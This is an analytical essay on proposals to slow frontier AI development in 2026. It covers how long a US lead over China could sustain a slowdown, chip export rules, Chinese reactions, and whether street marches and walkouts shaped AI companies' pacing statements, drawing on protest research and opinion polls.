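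If American companies slow to a fraction *p* of their normal speed for *T* months while Chinese companies carry on as before, the American lead shrinks by (1 − *p*)*T* months. An eight-month lead would therefore be used up after eight months of a full pause (*p* = 0), 16 months at half speed, or 32 months at three-quarters speed.

All three would delay the most advanced American models by the same eight months. A gentler slowdown spreads the delay over a longer period. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work, so by his own rule the United States would need a lead of 12 to 24 months. In a policy paper on the state of the race in 2028, Anthropic argued that a lead of exactly that size was possible if Washington stopped Chinese companies from evading chip controls and copying American models. This helps explain why Amodei, when he called for a slowdown in his September essay, also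 urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China".

How long a slowdown can last depends on the rival's speed. If the lead is *L* months, the rival moves at *q* times normal speed, and American companies slow to *p* times normal speed, the slowdown can last *L*/(*q* − *p*) months. The examples below all assume that American companies run at half speed (*p* = 0.5).

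| What happens | Lead in months | Rival's speed | How long half speed can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival carries on as before | 8 | 1 | 16 months |
| The rival steals a model and closes most of the gap | 2 | 1 | 4 months |
| Chip controls slow the rival by a quarter | 8 | 0.75 | 32 months |
| The rival's own AI speeds up its research by half | 8 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Half of the rival's progress comes from copying | 8 | 0.75 | 32 months |

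Copying appears to help the United States in the last row because the rival slows down when the models it copies improve more slowly. The usual way to copy is distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. *America First*, a newsletter post on pacing, suggests that if Chinese progress depends on American models, the United States might be able to slow AI without an agreement. In the extreme case where *q* always equals *p*, the lead never shrinks.

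Anthropic's own complaints lend this argument some support. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation. A company that relies on distillation can come close to the leader, but it needs something else to overtake it. It is unclear how much Chinese companies could do without American models to copy, so a long American slowdown would be risky.

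### How far behind China is

Most estimates put the American lead at less than eight months. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In October 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) put the lead in research and development at a few months. The United States could go at half speed for a year before using up a six-month lead, but for only six months if the lead were three months.

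Rankings of public models give a similar picture. Artificial Analysis ranked two American models first and second overall in mid-November. On December 3, its top-ranked open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. These rankings may understate the American lead because American companies have stronger unreleased models, but Chinese companies may be holding some back too.

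The difference in computing power is much larger. Parrack, who writes for the research organization Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times as much as China. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would reach only 4% of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Parrack thinks this advantage would let American companies pace themselves without falling behind. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The American company could then match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

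But if American companies do research almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing quickly. Anthropic says the lead isn't larger because Chinese companies distill American models, smuggle chips and rent computing power abroad. Theft could erase the lead even faster, and Parrack warns that the companies are not on track to protect their models from a foreign government. A slowdown would give them time to improve security. He also argues that rushing causes delays of its own, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided two months of such setbacks, an eight-month lead would last 20 months at half speed instead of 16.

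METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a slowdown could lose it even less ground to Chinese companies. If they had not sped up, Anthropic could halve its current pace without losing any. But they are probably using AI in their research too. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. He expects AI to write them as well as he does within six months to a year (Zhang, 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*).

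Bauschard questions whether any single number can describe the lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories or better defenses against hacking. He also warns that Beijing, facing an overwhelming American lead, could act before it became permanent. A larger lead would let the United States slow down alone for longer, but it would also give China more to fear.

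### The chip rule of November 19

Amodei had also asked Washington to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in data centers outside China. Two months later, the government restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on November 19. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Until then, Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them.

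The effect depends on how many licenses officials grant and how well they enforce the rule. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. Release timing is only a rough measure of progress, but if every Chinese company slowed by half, American companies could also slow by half indefinitely without losing their lead.

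The rule could also help with verification, because enforcing it means finding out where advanced chips are and who uses them. But the United States would be checking on China, and the Chinese government is unlikely to accept that as the start of a mutual agreement.

### What people in China have said

Beijing's first response to Amodei's essay was hostile. The foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and the commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei asked for restrictions to hold China back while accepting that pacing would eventually need its cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

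Xiang identified a real tension: limits on China's chips make an American slowdown safer if there is no agreement, but they also make an agreement harder to reach, because China would be promising to stop while behind. The state-run Global Times gathered these comments for a report on the essay, so they are better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese researchers think in private.

According to an analysis from Fudan University (2026), some observers also suspected commercial motives, linking Anthropic's talk of a pause to its valuation. The analysis noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before it published Favaro and Clark's essay in June.

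In a more personal post, Liu wrote that if he held up DeepSeek's work, other companies' models would still develop and end his career anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded. Marks gave a similar reason for why Anthropic keeps building. But Liu also wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, so he would probably not welcome a pause that left them ahead. He speaks only for himself, and no major Chinese developer appears to have promised to pause if the others did.

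Singer thought Beijing's rejection reflected the current rivalry, and argued that its position could change if Chinese companies began to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. An incident like the one at Hugging Face, but involving Chinese AI agents, would test his prediction.

In late September, within two weeks of the essay, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, with talks on AI to follow in November, Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xi said AI should remain "under human control", while Trump planned to leave regulation "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields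 AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

Arms control also began with small steps, which gives some reason for hope. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first limited their long-range missiles. MIRI's plan would likewise start with measures to build confidence and openness. But if forecasts that AI will replace human AI researchers in 2027 are even roughly right, there may not be nine years to wait. A hotline also helps only once something has gone wrong, and neither leader offered to limit training.

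The law professor Peter Salib was more skeptical about goodwill. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), he argued that China would never accept a deal that kept it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual one. The November rule could serve as such a threat, but only if Washington were willing to relax it in return for a verified pause. In early December, Congress was considering tightening the controls.

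Lifland wants an immediate American pause partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. This goes further than the marchers' conditional pause, because American companies would stop before anyone in China had agreed to stop. It would also use up some of the American lead. If that lead were six months, a full pause during three months of negotiation would cut it to three. If the talks then failed, American companies could work at half speed for only six more months before China caught up.

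## Whether protest changes what companies and governments do

The organizers expected marches to work indirectly, by changing what employees, journalists and executives were willing to say about a pause. Trazzi had explained this more fully in a reply to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group that ran the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, and he referred readers to that reply in his notice for the July march. Grace had argued for pausing as soon as possible, and thought many people withheld their support because a pause seemed impossible.

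### How the marches are meant to work

According to Trazzi, coalition groups that already campaign on other issues bring members who are beginning to worry about AI, and a mixed crowd shows them that others share the worry. The crowd also gives reporters something to cover, and Trazzi pointed to stories about the march held in March in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Atlantic, and in outlets in Brazil and Spain. In Trazzi's account, coverage keeps the idea of a pause in public view, so interviewers ask chief executives about it, and the executives have to answer.

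Trazzi's example was the DeepMind hunger strike. Four months later, at Davos, Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would do what the strikers had requested. The timing fits Trazzi's account, but people had been publicly debating a pause since 2023, and Chang could have thought of the question without the strike. She could settle this by explaining where the question came from.

Protest can also influence a company through its employees. In a 2025 exchange about the hunger strikes, Trazzi argued that a protest at Anthropic's entrance would start more internal debate than one at a company whose staff cared less about safety. He believed that the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had come from safety-minded employees and from Amazon, a large investor. AI companies compete hard for researchers, so a chief executive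 has reason to listen to them. Investors might also accept a pledge more readily if it looks like a response to visible public pressure.

The organizers claim some results already. After the march in March, Anthropic published its June essay on pausing, and OpenAI called for an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Trazzi wrote that the group had reasons to think its protest was "instrumental" for OpenAI but had to keep them private for now. Until he publishes them, the only evidence available to outsiders is that both companies' statements came after the march.

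### Doubts about marching

Mikhail Samin, another AI safety advocate, called the 2025 fasts "vibe-protesting" and doubted that AI companies would give in to a hunger strike by a few outsiders. Trazzi replied that DeepMind could reasonably agree to make a conditional statement, given what Hassabis had already said about safety. In March, Futurism wrote that the fast outside Anthropic had failed to pause development of Claude. No AI protest so far has achieved a pause. Trazzi's own goal was a public statement from Hassabis, and the London strikers got something close to that, though their strike may not have prompted it.

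In an older forum thread, *What is the risk level above which you’d be OK with pausing*, a commenter who claims no expertise suspects that protest works best against simple and widespread political oppression, while progress on complex technical issues usually comes through channels that can convey more detail. The commenter credits the staff of RAND, a research institute that advised the US government, with a lot of influence, and warns that campaigners' choice of method affects whom they appeal to. If officials come to associate a pause with street protest, they may take the experts who favor one less seriously.

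This objection applies only partly to the July demand, because the demand fits in one sentence. Deciding who would verify a pause and what would end it still requires experts. But a movement can have both a simple demand and experts. MIRI, for example, was drafting a treaty while its president spoke at marches.

The evidence from the September march favors the doubters. Barmann mentioned it beforehand in a morning roundup, alongside a wildfire and an orchestra strike. Torrez's summary lacked the precision that had attracted Sloan in July. A march can't spread the idea of a pause through coverage that omits it. The small turnout may also have done harm, since an official who saw two dozen people at City Hall could have concluded that few voters cared.

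### What led to the September 12 statements

The September march can't have caused the executives' statements, which came five days before it. The earlier marches could have contributed, but there are strong competing explanations.

| Possible influence | Timing | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marches of March and July | The second came nine weeks before Amodei's essay | They publicly asked him for a statement about pausing | He promised no pause and gave other reasons for writing |
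| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21 | Amodei named it as a reason | More than seven weeks passed before he wrote |
| AI speeding up its own development | Since about the summer | Amodei named it as a reason | It also gave companies a reason to race |
| Coxon's resignation | The same week | It set off a public argument among AI researchers | Amodei may have begun the essay earlier |
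| Elections and share sales | The autumn | Executives had reasons to influence voters, lawmakers and investors | Warning that AI could be disastrous is an odd way to sell shares in it |

Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, presents the essay as a real reversal caused by the two developments Amodei named. Amodei's explanation deserves weight, though executives have little reason to credit protesters outside their offices. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* also treats the break-in as the turning point, and recalls that researchers sounded optimistic a few months earlier. If that one writer's impression is right, the March march had done little to change the mood among researchers.

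Coxon reached far more people than any march. The post announcing the resignation had 172 million views, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Views are a loose measure of attention, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

The July letter on pacing is a partial test of the claim about employees. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduced a count from the evening of July 28, when 546 of Anthropic's roughly 5,567 employees (9.8%) had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind together. Trazzi had predicted that Anthropic's staff would respond most. But they were probably more worried than their peers before anyone marched, and OpenAI had disclosed its part in the break-in only a week before the count.

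Karpf pointed out that Anthropic, already in the lead, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was boasting of a $30 trillion market as it prepared to sell shares. A leading company may benefit if AI development slows. That commercial motive could help explain why Amodei wanted a slowdown, but it doesn't explain why he wrote that week.

Stop the AI Race had marched on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and leading figures at all four supported pacing on September 12. It had never marched on Meta, whose chief executive wrote a few days later that companies have a natural incentive to make AI safe. The marches may not explain this difference, because the organizers had chosen companies whose leaders already talked about the danger.

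Dated drafts of Amodei's essay and internal messages from the days around each march would help separate these explanations. A researcher could also compare the share of employees who signed the July letter at the San Francisco offices with the share at the same companies' offices elsewhere. If the marches influenced employees, the San Francisco share should be higher even among people doing similar work.

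Even a small effect could be worth having. Suppose that, after everything else that happened that summer, Amodei had a 50% chance of writing such an essay without the marches and a 55% chance with them. If he wrote one, the chance that the marches made the difference would be 1 in 11 (5/55). Nobody knows the real figures, but a few Saturday afternoons is little time to give for a chance like that.

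Anthropic's later training delay raises the same problem of attribution. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

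### What research on protest has found

People tend to march where support for their cause is already growing, so it is hard to tell whether a later success came from the march or from the support. Some researchers address this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a march with places where it stayed dry, because rain keeps people at home but has nothing to do with their politics.

Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement, held across the United States on April 15, 2009. They compared places that had about the same chance of rain that day, some of which got at least a tenth of an inch while others stayed dry. In the dry places, the movement was stronger afterward, members of Congress voted more conservatively, and Republicans won more votes in 2010. Suppose 1,000 people marched in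 a dry town and 600 in a similar wet one, and Republicans later gained 2,000 more votes in the dry town. The 400 extra marchers would have added five votes each. The study's actual estimate was also well above one vote per protester.

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. The Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in counties near nonviolent protests. Using rainfall in April 1968, Wasow estimated that violent protests moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%. Nonviolent protests were most effective at winning coverage when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Stop the AI Race marched peacefully with a police escort, which avoided the harm Wasow found from violent protests but made the march a less dramatic story.

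Neither result applies well to a march of two dozen people. Several hundred thousand people joined the Tea Party rallies, which took place in hundreds of locations on one day, and many went on to organize locally. If each September marcher had moved five votes, the total would have been 120 in a city with about half a million registered voters, and the marchers had no candidate to send them to.

Brayden King and Sarah Soule's *Social Movements as Extra-institutional Entrepreneurs* (2007) examined protests against American corporations from 1962 to 1990, which are closer to what the marchers were doing. It compared each target's share price with the price that general market movements would predict. Protests had more influence when they drew more coverage and concerned workers or consumers. They had less when the company had already been in the news a lot, presumably because investors had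 other information about it. OpenAI and Anthropic are in the news every day. Neither had publicly traded shares in September, so the marchers couldn't have moved a share price. Anthropic has since listed, so later protests could affect its share price.

A small protest can matter if enough people notice it. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) uses surveys of more than 1,400 people in Britain, taken before and after a week in which Just Stop Oil, a radical climate group, disrupted traffic on the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence than the rainfall studies. If AI protests had a similar effect, calls for a full pause could make pacing look moderate,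 which would help Amodei's proposal more than the marchers' own.

In August, thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before they were removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). This disruption drew national coverage with about half as many people as marched in San Francisco in September, but it is unclear whether it won any support.

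### The October 20 walkout

Stop the AI Race does not appear to have led another march by early December, but it joined a larger campaign. On Tuesday, October 20, people in 50 American cities and on college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development while the public and Congress set rules for it. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit launched in August by climate activists, civil rights leaders and labor unions, organized the rallies, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’*.

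About two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI in San Francisco, where Max Blair, an organizer with Stop the AI Race, spoke. Signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The crowd was about as large as the one on September 17, although Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* listed 18 partner organizations, including National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement. So a broad coalition doesn't guarantee a bigger crowd, at least on a weekday. One speaker at the march in March thought nearly everyone there had come because they knew somebody else who was going, and national partners can't easily provide those personal connections.

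The walkout still had an advantage over the San Francisco marches because it reached many congressional districts on one day, as the Tea Party rallies did. But if every city had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been only about 1,200.

Irreplaceable compared its campaign to the nuclear freeze movement, writing that a million people filled Central Park on June 12, 1982, "and Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This leaves out several years. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe that November, and Soviet negotiators walked out of talks in response. The two countries did not agree to eliminate their medium-range missiles until December 1987. The freeze movement may well have helped to bring that about, but the agreement came more than five years after a rally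 thousands of times larger than the one outside OpenAI.

### What the public wants

A poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published on October 8, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). While 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, few people thought either party was better on the issue. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. About as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half wanted it to prioritize competing with China.

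Someone who answers "too fast" might want a complete stop or only a slightly longer wait between models, so these figures don't show support for a pause. A September CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. On that evidence, the public is closer to Amodei's pacing than to the marchers' pause, though people might answer differently if asked about stopping on the condition that every other country stopped too.

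The polls also suggest that campaigners need to organize people more than persuade them. If 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast, and San Francisco resembles the country, several hundred thousand people in the city hold that view. Fewer than one in 10,000 of them marched in September, and the larger July crowd amounted to well under one in 1,000.

### Congress and Sacramento

MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), quoted a US senator as saying that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". By September 9, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut had written of "a blind race to build a death machine first". On September 3, two weeks before the march, Sanders had called for a ban on superintelligence, so the march can't have given him the idea for his bill with Casar. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote by early December.

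Some kind of federal AI law became more likely after the Democrats won the November elections. Lotz wrote on November 30 that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for new restrictions were building. Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Amodei has outlined a law with audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would give lawmakers who want to act a milder option than the Sanders bill.

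The march was poorly timed to influence the Legislature in Sacramento. The California constitution bars the Legislature from passing bills after August 31 in an even-numbered year, except urgent measures and a few other kinds. A new session is due to open on December 7, when any legislator who wants a pause could introduce a bill. SB 53's clause against local rules would not block a state bill.
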